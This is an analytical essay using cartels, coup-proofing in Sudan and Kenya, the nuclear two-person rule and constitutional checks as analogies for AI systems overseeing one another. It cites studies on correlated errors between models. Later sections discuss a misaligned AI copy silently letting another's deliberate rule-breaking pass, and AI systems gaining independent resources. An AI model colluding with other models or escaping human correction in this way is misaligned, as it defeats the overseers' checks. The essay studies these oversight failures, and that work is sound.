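Many cartels last for years, though most would collapse before any authority had to act if betrayal were as tempting as Stigler thought. In the statistical samples that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, average lifetimes ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, and between 12 and 37 percent of cartels lasted ten years or more. The De Beers diamond cartel operated for about a century before its first breakdown. Betrayal does end some cartels quickly. One in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted eleven months before a producer charged much less than the agreed price.

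Cheating broke up cartels less often than the theory suggests. In the survey's nineteen industry case studies, it ended fewer than a tenth of the cartels. New competitors ended over a third, and disputes over terms, such as how to divide the market, ended about a quarter. Older statistical studies attributed 24 to 59 percent of breakdowns to cheating or disagreement, but they counted secret price cuts and open quarrels together.

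Successful cartels survive cheating because they have better ways to deal with it than a price war, which hurts every member. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, senior executives set the broad terms and lower-ranking ones exchanged monthly sales figures. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from one that had sold less. American sugar refiners had an association, the Sugar Institute, that worked something like a court, where an accused firm could argue its innocence, though it had no police force behind it.

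*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted after 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. About a third had agreed how to compensate members whose sales fell short of their share, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, perhaps because cartels that need to punish members are already in trouble.

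Almost 80 percent of the 81 cartels ended when an antitrust authority intervened. About a sixth ended earlier, through cheating or competition from outsiders, and cheating was the main cause in only six. These figures probably exaggerate the authorities' role, since cartels that died quickly and quietly would seldom have been prosecuted. They also leave out any cartel that is still running undetected. But they show that many conspirators kept their agreements for years and stopped only when someone with legal power intervened.

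### Conspirators need an enforcer too

It seems so far that customers need a state more than the companies do. But a state can also help companies conspire. If one cement company could sue the other for undercutting it, the cartel would no longer depend only on the companies' patience.

Suppose the companies sign a contract under which anyone who undercuts the agreed price pays a penalty of 0.2π, and a court will collect it in the same period. There are no antitrust fines. A company that keeps to the agreement earns 0.5π a period, while one that undercuts takes π and pays 0.2π, which leaves 0.8π. The cartel then holds if

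0.5π / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.8π, so 1 − δ ≤ 0.625, and δ ≥ 0.375.

Without a court to enforce the agreement, the patience threshold was 0.5. If a court enforced a penalty of 0.5π for undercutting, the companies would need no patience, because undercutting would earn no more in a single period than keeping to the agreement. A judge who refuses to enforce the contract therefore weakens the cartel without fining or forbidding anything.

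Under the common law, judges in England and the United States often treated price-fixing agreements as restraints of trade and refused to enforce those they found unreasonable. Firms were usually free to meet and set a price, but if one of them broke the agreement, the others couldn't collect the penalty it had agreed to pay. The Sherman Act of 1890 went further in the United States by making price-fixing a federal crime.

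The German courts took the opposite course. In 1897, the Reichsgericht, the German Empire's highest court, decided a dispute among wood-pulp producers in Saxony who had agreed to sell only through a joint agency and to pay a penalty for any sales outside it. When one member sold on its own, the association sued, and the court upheld the contract, so German cartels could now use the courts to punish members who broke their agreements. The judges held that freedom of trade did not prevent producers from protecting themselves against ruinously low prices, though they left room to reject agreements that aimed at a monopoly or at exploiting consumers.

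It is hard to measure how much government help matters to cartels. American railways in the nineteenth century could not enforce their price agreements, which generally lasted two to five years before new competitors or secret cheating broke them. Some historians think these failures explain why the United States created the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator that could use state power to achieve what voluntary agreements had not. Japanese export cartels, which had active government support, lasted ten years on average, the longest of any statistical sample that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed.

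But many cartels managed without such support. Between the world wars, members of international cartels generally assumed that their contracts were legal but unenforceable in court. They could meet openly, exchange figures and agree on penalties, but they had to collect the penalties themselves. Seventy-one of these cartels lasted 8.3 years on average, even though the Second World War cut many short. The 81 convicted cartels, which had to meet in secret, lasted about as long. The samples differ too much for a fair comparison, and the second contains only cartels that got caught, but neither suggests that conspirators usually fail without a court.

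Firms can also learn to collude under a state's protection and keep colluding after that protection ends. From 1933 to 1935, the American government let industries write "codes of fair competition" that in effect exempted them from antitrust law. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down, but one study of the steel industry found that producers kept cooperating, with brief periods of mild price-cutting when demand fell unexpectedly.

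### If the state disappeared

The effect of removing the state on the two cement companies would depend on what the state had been doing. If an antitrust authority had been fining cartels and rewarding confession, the threshold would fall from 0.7 to 0.5, making collusion easier. If a court had been enforcing cartel contracts, the threshold would rise from 0.375 to 0.5, making collusion harder. Most conspirators in Europe and the United States now live under laws that punish them and refuse to enforce their deals. They already collude without a court's help, so removing the state would free them from the threat of punishment.

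The companies might also enforce their agreement themselves. A company with armed guards could seize a traitor's trucks instead of suing for the penalty. If the traitor expected to lose property worth 0.2π, the threshold would fall to 0.375 again. The threat would work only if the company were strong enough to carry it out and expected to gain by doing so.

But the same guards could make collusion more dangerous. Each company would have to wonder whether its partner was saving its profits for an attack. Without a state, a company that trusted the wrong partner could lose its plant, not just money. Some rivals might therefore fight over a market they could have shared.

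Customers benefit from rivalry between firms because a firm can win them only by offering a better price or product. The state helps to maintain this by forbidding sabotage and protecting property. These protections matter most for newcomers, which often end cartels. When a European cartel of heating-pipe makers tried to drive out a competitor called Powerpipe, it allegedly lured away the firm's managers and interfered with its contracts. Powerpipe complained to the European Commission, whose investigation led to the cartel members' conviction.

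Without a state, a newcomer offering cement at $80 a tonne would have nobody to complain to, and the two companies could burn down its kiln. The builders would want to protect the newcomer, because they would save $20 on every tonne, but could do so only if they were strong enough to fight both companies.

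## Rival intelligence agencies and armed services

Governments set their own security services against each other to get better information and to prevent coups. When the aim is information, the rivalry can resemble a lawsuit, because the government has authority over the services and can dismiss them. A ruler who fears a coup is in a weaker position, because the services he has to control hold most of the weapons.

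### Team A and Team B

By the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had been enlarging its nuclear forces for a decade, and American officials disagreed about why. The CIA and the other intelligence agencies described these forces each year in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for the president. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the estimates were too complacent, and in August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to order a competing analysis. The CIA's director, William Colby, postponed it, with the unanimous support of the agencies' chiefs. His successor, George Bush, agreed to it the next year.

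The board's next chairman, Leo Cherne, sent Bush the rules in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*. The agencies' own analysts would write the usual estimate as "Team A". Bush would choose three issues and appoint a B Team of experts for each, after consulting the White House and the board. Both sides would work separately, using the same secret information, and then exchange drafts. They would meet to make each side defend its evidence before equally expert opponents, not to reach a compromise. Each side would then revise its draft and comment in writing on the other's. Bush would issue the official estimate, and selected readers would receive the B Teams' reports with it.

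Two of the B Teams dealt with technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives and became famous as Team B. It had twelve weeks at most. According to its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the organisers deliberately chose members known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They asked the team whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested.

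Team B argued that US intelligence agencies had underestimated Soviet ambitions. It said the agencies had good technical data about Soviet weapons but little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted, so they assumed that those leaders thought like Americans, which Team B called "mirror-imaging". Because Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, the analysts supposed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Team B thought that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that they wanted superiority over the United States and might think they could achieve it.

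Team A did not fully agree about Soviet objectives. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, Bush wrote that the work had revealed a wide range of views on them and that there was very little hard evidence. He sent a further estimate that laid out two lines of argument without choosing between them. The agencies agreed that the Soviet leaders sought a military advantage and had never accepted that a fixed number of weapons was enough for deterrence. But some analysts thought the leaders saw the ability to win a nuclear war as a realistic goal, and others did not.

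Later evidence counts against Team B on this central question. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes interviews in which the officials recalled a 1968 Defence Ministry study. It found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Official ideology held that the country could survive one, but nobody in the leadership believed this. The former officials may have wanted to look less warlike than they had been, but they also attributed the build-up to pressure from their defence industry for more weapons. The History News Network reports from the same interviews that Soviet leaders felt insecure even when they had more long-range missiles than the United States.

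Team B also accused the agencies of playing down the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. Air Force intelligence argued that the bomber could reach the United States, while the CIA expected the Soviet Union to use it in Europe and Asia. The CIA turned out to be right, according to its own retrospective, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

But the agencies had also made serious mistakes. In 1964, they saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the number of American long-range missiles, which it later exceeded. The CIA's retrospective does find mirror-imaging in the estimates, but in a place the critics had overlooked. American analysts thought mostly about weapons that could reach the United States, so they underestimated the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960, they expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 250 launchers for medium- and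 intermediate-range missiles, but it deployed 709.

An outside challenge was therefore reasonable, but this one was badly organised. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978), in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, examined the procedure without judging which side was right about the Soviet Union. It found that the technical teams had been the most useful, with give and take on both sides, but that the choice of members for the team on objectives had determined its conclusions in advance. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to argue with eminent opponents, and somebody leaked a garbled version to the press.

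The senators disagreed about the exercise. Gary Hart called it little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that it makes sense to ask people who doubted past estimates why they were wrong. He has a point, since nobody expects a lawyer to be neutral. But each side in a lawsuit chooses its own lawyer, whereas here the board that wanted a gloomier estimate helped choose the challengers. The agencies, meanwhile, had to represent a range of views and looked like doves by comparison.

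The contest never endangered the government that held it. Ford's officials set the questions, controlled access to the evidence and decided what to do with the answers. The B Teams were temporary, President Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977, and none of the contestants could have refused to disband.

### How counterbalancing works

A ruler who counterbalances has to rely on people who could refuse. Suppose a president fears the generals of his army of 50,000 and creates a presidential guard of 5,000. The guard's commander reports to the president, so a general who plans a coup can't order the guard to stay in its barracks. The president recruits guardsmen from a region that supplies few army officers, so plotters have fewer friends who could help them approach the guard. He pays the guard from a separate budget so that the army can't cut its funding.

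He also has each service spy on the other. A general plotting against him needs accomplices, and anyone the general approaches might report the plot for a reward. This resembles a leniency programme for cartels, and like one, it depends on someone who can protect the informer and punish the rest.

If a coup begins anyway, the guard doesn't have to defeat the whole army. Many officers will wait to see who is winning. If the guard can hold the palace and the radio station for a day, these officers may stay out of the coup because they think it could fail.

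A president is formally a sovereign who can dismiss any general, but he can punish one service only if another will carry out his orders. Civilian control under a constitution may give him other support, but a dictator often has little force beyond the services themselves. Counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets rival services against each other, is therefore the closest human case to doing the same with AI systems. Humans who could no longer defeat any of the systems would likewise have to rely on one to stop another.

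Whether the guard will fight depends on what its commander expects to get from each side. Say his post is worth 10 to him. If he resists the coup and wins, he keeps it. If he resists and loses, he goes to prison, which is worth −20. If he stands aside, the coup succeeds and he gets whatever the plotters have offered him, *s*. With a chance *q* of winning, resistance is worth

10*q* − 20(1 − *q*) = 30*q* − 20,

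so he resists if 30*q* − 20 > *s*, or *q* > (20 + *s*)/30.

If the plotters intend to disband the guard and give him nothing, he fights if his chance of winning is better than two in three. If they offer him a job worth 4, he fights only if his chance is above 80 percent. If they offer him 10, as much as he has now, he won't fight even if he is certain to win.

The commander also has to believe that the generals will honor their offer. They resent his guard and might arrest him once the president is gone. A weak guard could do little to stop them, so its commander has good reason to stay loyal. If he has enough troops to defend his share of power after the coup, accepting is less risky. A ruler who strengthens the guard therefore makes it better at resisting a coup, but also more attractive as a partner in one.

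### Evidence from coups

Erica De Bruin, an American political scientist, has done much of the cross-national research on this. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on countries' security forces over time with sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, mainly because counterbalancing gave some soldiers an incentive to resist the coup, and less because it made it harder for the services to coordinate.

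If this carries over to AI, cutting off communication between rival systems may protect humans less than ensuring that some of the systems would lose from a takeover. But if every important service joins a conspiracy, nobody is left to resist. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* quotes De Bruin's observation that plotters who coordinate extensively beforehand may be able to just announce that they have taken power, without moving any troops.

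De Bruin (2020) warned in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* that creating a new force to counterbalance the regular army causes resentment within it and can provoke new coup attempts. The book uses data on security forces in 100 countries, according to New Books Network's *Erica De Bruin, "How to Prevent Coups d'État"*. Her earlier paper made a stronger claim, according to a summary by Hamilton College, where she teaches: counterbalancing frequently provokes the coups it is meant to prevent, even though it makes them less likely to succeed. The army may see the new guard as a threat to its budget and status, and it has reason to act before the guard is ready.

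A new guard could still make a ruler safer, even if it provokes more coup attempts. Suppose the army attempts a coup in 4 percent of years and succeeds half the time, so the ruler has a 2 percent chance of losing power to a coup each year. A new guard then cuts the success rate to one quarter. The ruler's annual risk falls to 1.5 percent if the army now tries in 6 percent of years, but rises to 2.5 percent if it tries in 10 percent. Because the guard halves the success rate, it makes the ruler safer only if it less than doubles the rate of attempts.

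It is hard to tell how many of the extra coup attempts a new force causes, because rulers tend to create one when they already fear a coup, and some of those attempts would have happened anyway. Timing also matters. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on recent research suggesting that timing is essential to success, and examines how dictators divide their forces after a failed coup despite the risk that the army will retaliate. That could be a good moment, because the ruler has an excuse to purge his officers and the army may be too disorganised to object. If so, the average effect of all new forces would be a poor guide for a ruler whose army is still strong and united.

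De Bruin also warns that counterbalancing can affect the risk of civil war. A guard that can resist the army needs its own weapons and command, and it will still have them if the ruler falls.

### Sudan

Omar al-Bashir took power in Sudan through a military coup in 1989 and had good reason to expect another. In 2013, his government formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) from the Janjaweed, militias that had fought for it in the western region of Darfur. According to Al Majalla's *The RSF*, Bashir and his Islamist allies feared both rebels and a coup by their own army. D'Agoôt's *How the Rise of the Rapid Support Forces Sparked Sudan's Meteoric Descent* puts more weight on the rebels and describes the RSF as a cheap way to fight them that grew beyond that purpose. Counterbalancing the army was therefore probably only part of the plan at first.

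Bashir built up the RSF and the intelligence service to counter the army. The Conversation reports that he also wanted to keep the army from allying with the civilian opposition. The RSF had its own commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, and soon had its own money. It joined the war in Yemen at Bashir's invitation and took control of much of Sudan's gold exports. The army responded by expanding its businesses, which ranged from telecoms to meat processing.

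Separate funding is supposed to keep one service from controlling another. In Sudan, it also made both services less dependent on the ruler. Bashir could threaten to cut their budgets, but that is a weaker threat to a commander with income from a gold mine. AI systems that earned their own money and owned their own computers would also depend less on the humans they were supposed to protect.

Mass protests against Bashir began at the end of 2018. According to Middle East Eye, Hemedti and an army general, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, told him to step down in April 2019. The RSF had killed protesters for Bashir in the past, but this time it protected them, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *Spoils of the War Economy Drive Sudan's Bloody Civil Conflict*. Neither commander had to fight for him, and both kept their forces and gained a share of power. In terms of the earlier calculation,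 *s* was large, and the size of the protests made *q* small.

For a while, civilians gained from the rivalry. The two forces shared power with civilian politicians in a transitional government that was supposed to lead to democracy. Kurtz (2024) argues in *Power Relations in Sudan after the Fall of Bashir* that competition within the security sector made this government possible. Presumably each force preferred a partnership with civilians to rule by the other.

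The partnership lasted about two years. At dawn on 25 October 2021, the army, the RSF and the intelligence service took up positions around Khartoum and arrested the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, and other politicians. Burhan said the army had acted to prevent a civil war. The civilians had no armed force that could resist, and the services that might have checked each other had colluded.

Once Burhan and Hemedti had pushed the civilians aside, nobody above them could settle their disputes. According to Middle East Eye, the RSF had at least 100,000 fighters, a network of companies and the sponsorship of the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming it. A plan to merge the RSF into the army would have deprived Hemedti of the troops that protected him, and he had no good reason to trust any promise Burhan made about what would happen afterwards. If the RSF stayed separate, Burhan faced a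 growing rival. The two forces went to war on 15 April 2023.

Neither side has spared civilians. By early November 2025, the monitoring group ACLED had recorded nearly 49,800 deaths, almost 15,300 of them in attacks that targeted civilians (Anews, *Sudan war civilian deaths hit new high*, 2025). The count is incomplete. *UN rights chief says civilian deaths in Sudan war more than doubled* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the war has driven more than 12 million people from their homes. A United Nations mission found evidence suggesting genocide in the siege of El Fasher, a city in Darfur, and its capture by the RSF in October 2025.

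The killing continued in 2026. UN investigators verified at least 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October, more than 1,630 of them from drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). The investigators believe the real number is considerably higher. They documented 39 drone strikes on markets in the first half of the year.

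Sudan shows that a counterweight can help remove the ruler who built it up and then fight the army for control of the country. One case can't show how often this happens, or that Bashir was wrong to build up the RSF if all he cared about was staying in office. He lasted more than five years after he formed it, and without it the army might have removed him sooner. Counterbalancing also mainly protects rulers against plots by soldiers, and he fell during a mass uprising. The war has other causes, including gold, foreign sponsors and decades of fighting in Darfur.

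Daniel arap Moi, the president of Kenya, fared better. In August 1982, junior members of the air force seized the national radio station and announced that they had overthrown him. The army and the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, quickly put down the revolt, and Moi stayed in office until 2002. The resistance fits De Bruin's explanation, because senior officers in the army and the police had little to gain from a government of junior airmen, whereas Hemedti could expect to keep his army and share power with Burhan. But the airmen were poorly organised and had not won over the other services, so they might have failed against any ruler.

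## The two-person rule in nuclear command

The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons relies on mutual observation rather than rivalry. The people who work with the weapons watch each other, but they have the same employer and the same mission, and none of them gains if another fails. A presidential guard, by contrast, watches the army because a coup would hurt the guard.

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), at least two authorised people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon or certain designated components, unless a safety rule makes an exception. They must know the safety and security requirements and be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. An honest person without this knowledge could not serve as the second person, because they wouldn't know which of the technician's actions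 were wrong.

The U.S. Air Force instruction *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which the service has since merged into a broader one, defines a *no-lone zone* as an area where at least two authorised people must be present. It is a violation for someone to be alone in such a zone with an opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if he touches nothing. Team members must step in at once to stop an unauthorised act and must report it to a supervisor. Two people who both have only interim certification can't form a team.

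A weapons technician does not benefit from finding her partner's mistakes the way a lawyer benefits from finding mistakes in the other side's case, so the rule depends on at least one of the two partners being attentive and loyal. But the partners also have no motive to slander each other or sabotage each other's work, which would be dangerous near a warhead.

### What the state supplies

The military chooses the two people and keeps checking them. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, an official certifies each person who will work with the weapons. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), a news site about security clearances, the official reviews the person's security investigation, personnel file and health records, and interviews them. Everyone selected is subject to drug testing, and people in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraphs. The official and others must keep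 observing everyone who is certified. The criteria quoted in *DOD Instruction 5210.42* (The President and the Bomb) include American citizenship and a security clearance, with a new investigation every five years.

The military can also remove people from this work. The Department of Defense (2012) specified in an earlier version of the policy that revoking a certification is neither a punishment nor grounds for disciplinary action. This presumably makes it easier to report a partner who is drinking or has stopped sleeping, because the report need not ruin his career.

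Military law gives people another reason to speak up. Under the Air Force's 2013 instruction, a service member who ignored the duty to stop or report an unauthorised act violated Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Inspectors normally visit every unit that stores, assembles, maintains or transports nuclear weapons at least every 24 months. The U.S. Air Force (2020) also requires safety managers at its bases to ensure that people follow the two-person rule and to make spot inspections.

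Crews also rotate. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force introduced 72-hour shifts for three-person missile crews in 2007 but later replaced them with 24-hour alerts for two-person crews. The long shifts had strained training and saved less manpower than the Air Force hoped. Still, a shorter shift gives two officers less time to plan something together.

Perhaps most importantly, the weapons do not belong to the pair. Armed guards protect them, and coded devices are meant to stop anyone arming or launching them without authorisation. Two technicians who agreed to misuse a warhead would still face the rest of the military. By contrast, when Burhan and Hemedti agreed to remove Sudan's civilian leaders, they answered to nobody stronger.

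The two-person rule keeps subordinates from acting without the sovereign. A technician, for example, needs a partner to service a warhead. But the rule doesn't restrain the sovereign. The President can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, since the President is the sole authority for their use under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024).

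### Cheating at Malmstrom

Colleagues who should watch each other may cover for each other instead. In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a proficiency test. Investigators had discovered the cheating during an investigation into illegal drugs. They implicated dozens of officers, including some who had known about the cheating but did not report it. The Air Force took the suspects off launch duty, disciplined many of them and removed several of their commanders.

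The cheating gave nobody the ability to launch a missile. But the military had screened these officers for reliability and expected them to report misconduct. They shared an interest in high marks, which affected their careers, and none of them lost anything when a colleague cheated. Investigators from outside the missile crews exposed the cheating, but they found it only by chance.

### How two people can fail together

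Two people can also fail together without agreeing to anything. Suppose each fails at a task with probability *p* = 0.001, and an accident happens only if both fail. If their failures are independent, the chance of an accident is *p*², or one in a million.

But the same cause may affect both people. The correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0 if one person's failure says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fail together. For two people with the same failure rate,

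ρ = (P(both fail) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

so P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If ρ is 0.05, the probability that both people fail is 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 51 in a million. Even this small correlation makes an accident about fifty times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent, because once the first person has failed, the second fails about 5 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent.

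A badly written manual could cause this. Suppose its instructions are confusing for one task in fifty, and each person has a 5 percent chance of getting such a task wrong but never fails at the others. Each person then fails at one task in a thousand. Both fail at 1/50 × 0.05² of tasks, or 50 in a million, even though neither influences the other.

These numbers are only illustrative, but the military does try to make some failures independent. The Air Force's 2013 instruction barred the people who stored and accounted for tamper-evident seals from installing them. Under the 2024 policy, people with access to a certain category of sensitive weapons information may not join a two-person team that could give them access to a weapon. The partners still share training, manuals and commanders, so their failures are probably still somewhat correlated.

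### Two AI systems as the pair

If two copies of an AI model receive the same input and answer without randomness, they should give the same answer. Their ρ would then be about 1, and the second copy would add no protection. But developers usually let a model's answers vary and can give each copy different instructions, so the copies may fail on different occasions.

This variation helps less than one might hope. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. They combined programs for the same problem by majority vote and compared the gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of five programs from one model achieved 24 percent of the expected gain, while groups from different models achieved 44 percent.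 Changing the instructions made almost no difference, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions. Telling a second copy to think differently may therefore be a poor substitute for using a different model.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation in the formula. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. The table shows what these results would mean if they also applied to systems that each failed once in a thousand tasks.

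| Pair | ρ | Joint failures per million tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent systems | 0 | 1 |
| Earlier example | 0.05 | 51 |
| Least correlated pair of models | 0.16 | 162 |
| Average pair of models | 0.39 | 392 |
| Most correlated pair of models | 0.60 | 603 |
| Systems that always fail together | 1 | 1,000 |

Choosing models from different developers made little difference in this test. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the most correlated pair was one model from Anthropic and one from Google.

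Adding more models didn't solve the problem either. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli's nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. This is a problem for proposals that rely on having many AI systems, because many systems may provide only a few independent checks.

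The table probably shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because Kohli's models were wrong on about 30 percent of the items, not 0.1 percent. Many of the items were also ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them, but ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation among the judges. On items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.3.

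These results don't show what ρ would be for very rare failures. It might be lower if the remaining failures were random accidents, or higher if they came from a few situations in which every model tends to fail. Nogueira and colleagues found more overlap on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary ones. But their measure of overlap rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary ones, which may account for much of the difference.

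Unclear instructions are one likely cause of shared errors, as in the example of the manual. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 48 programs written by AI agents produced 429 coincident failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers repeatedly traced the faults to a few weaknesses in the specification that all the programs followed. Even programs written independently by people often failed on the same inputs in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson. A majority vote among the agents' programs still reduced failures considerably, so checkers can be worth having even when their errors are correlated.

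Better models may be less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Neither study measured ρ as defined here, and developers have since released much more capable models, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

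*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. These figures compare the direction and size of the errors, not how often two models fail outright. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. The study suggests that overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures could lead models to make similar errors.

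A pair of systems can become safer even if ρ rises. When ρ is much larger than *p*, the chance of joint failure is roughly ρ*p*. If a new generation of models fails a tenth as often but has twice the correlation, joint failures fall to about a fifth of their former level. The second system still helps less than it would if the failures were independent, because it catches only about 1 − ρ of the first one's failures.

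All these studies measure mistakes, not deliberate misconduct. A misaligned AI might break a rule on purpose, and a second copy of it would probably have the same goals. The second copy could let the act pass without any message or prior agreement, so ρ for deliberate misconduct might be close to 1 even if the copies rarely made the same honest mistake. Models from different developers might be less likely to share a harmful goal, but their correlation on test questions can't show how much less likely. The military can bring in a different person when it no longer trusts a technician, but replacing an untrustworthy AI with another copy of the same model would leave the fault in place. Using a different model would help only if humans could still make the replacement.

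## Constitutions and other orders with nobody above them

On 24 July 1974, the United States Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tapes of his White House conversations. Nixon commanded the armed forces, while the court had a few police officers to guard its building. He obeyed, although one tape showed that he had tried to obstruct the Watergate burglary investigation. He resigned about two weeks after the ruling.

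The fruit grower who sued the weedkiller company could rely on a state stronger than her opponent. But no higher power could have punished Nixon if he had kept the tapes and stayed in office. Presidents, legislatures and courts have nevertheless kept each other within constitutional limits for long periods. If they can do this without a sovereign, rival AI systems might too, so constitutions are the best counterexample to the objection from enforcement.

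### Madison's primary control

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the *Federalist* papers in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the American Constitution. Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, doubted that written limits alone would keep each department of government within its powers. He wanted to give officials the legal means to resist the other departments and a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He therefore wanted the members of one department to have as little say as possible in appointing or paying the members of another.

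He also tried to match the rivals in strength. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he favoured splitting it into two chambers with different methods of election. He thought the president needed strengthening, but doubted that an absolute veto would be enough. A president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

The Foresight Institute's proposal for many AI systems that check each other borrows this part of Madison's design. But Madison called the rivalry between departments an auxiliary precaution and wrote that the primary control on a government is its dependence on the people.

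He explained how that control might work in *The Federalist 46* (1788), a reply to critics who feared that the new federal government would absorb the states. He complained that these critics treated the two levels of government as rivals "uncontrouled by any common superior" and forgot that the people held the ultimate authority over both. If the federal government overstepped its powers, people could refuse to cooperate with its officers, and state officials could obstruct them. If it attacked the authority of all the states, their governments would contact each other and plan a common resistance.

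Madison then considered what would happen in a war. He reckoned that no country could keep more than a hundredth of its population in a standing army, so the federal government could raise at most 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers. Nearly half a million militiamen would oppose them, roughly sixteen to twenty for every soldier. State-appointed officers would lead the militiamen, and governments they trusted would direct them. He thought this combination of arms and local organisation would bring down every tyranny in Europe.

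The courts have no such force of their own. In *The Federalist 78*, Hamilton (1788) called the judiciary the weakest branch because the executive commands the armed forces and the legislature controls the money. He wrote that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and depends on the executive even to carry out its judgments. He still thought that judges should refuse to apply laws that violate the Constitution. He argued that this would not make them superior to the legislature, because the people are superior to both and the Constitution expresses the people's will. But he admitted that judges would need unusual courage if most of the public supported the violation.

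Nixon's case fits this account fairly well. The court could not have taken the tapes from him by force. But by early August, senior members of his own party were telling him he had too few votes to survive a Senate trial. The senators had to think about their voters. If Nixon had ordered soldiers to keep him in office after his removal, they would probably have refused.

Madison in effect answers his critics that a constitution does have an enforcer, the people. This makes a constitution a weaker counterexample than it first appeared, since humans facing much stronger AI systems could not do what Madison's militia was meant to do. The people are an unusual enforcer, though, because no single farmer could punish a president, and half a million could do so only if enough of them acted at the same time.

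They also have to act for the person who needs protection. The census of 1790 counted nearly 700,000 enslaved people among 3.9 million inhabitants, and the Constitution required states to return those who escaped. The president, Congress and the courts checked each other for more than seventy years while slavery continued, so their rivalry did little to protect people who had no share of power.

### How citizens can restrain a ruler

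In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) models the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Officials respect limits on their power only if it is in their interest to do so. Citizens can make it so by resisting together, but their differences make it hard to agree on when to resist.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a king rules farmers and merchants. He can respect everyone's rights or seize 4 from the merchants. Each group that resists loses 1. If both groups resist, the merchants keep the 4 and the king loses his throne. If only one group resists, the resistance fails.

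| What happens in one year | King | Farmers | Merchants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The king respects everyone's rights | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| He robs the merchants and nobody resists | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| He robs them and only the merchants resist | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| He robs them and only the farmers resist | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| He robs them and both groups resist | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the farmers care only about this year, they stand aside, because they have lost nothing and resisting would leave them 1 worse off. The merchants expect this and submit, so the king takes the money.

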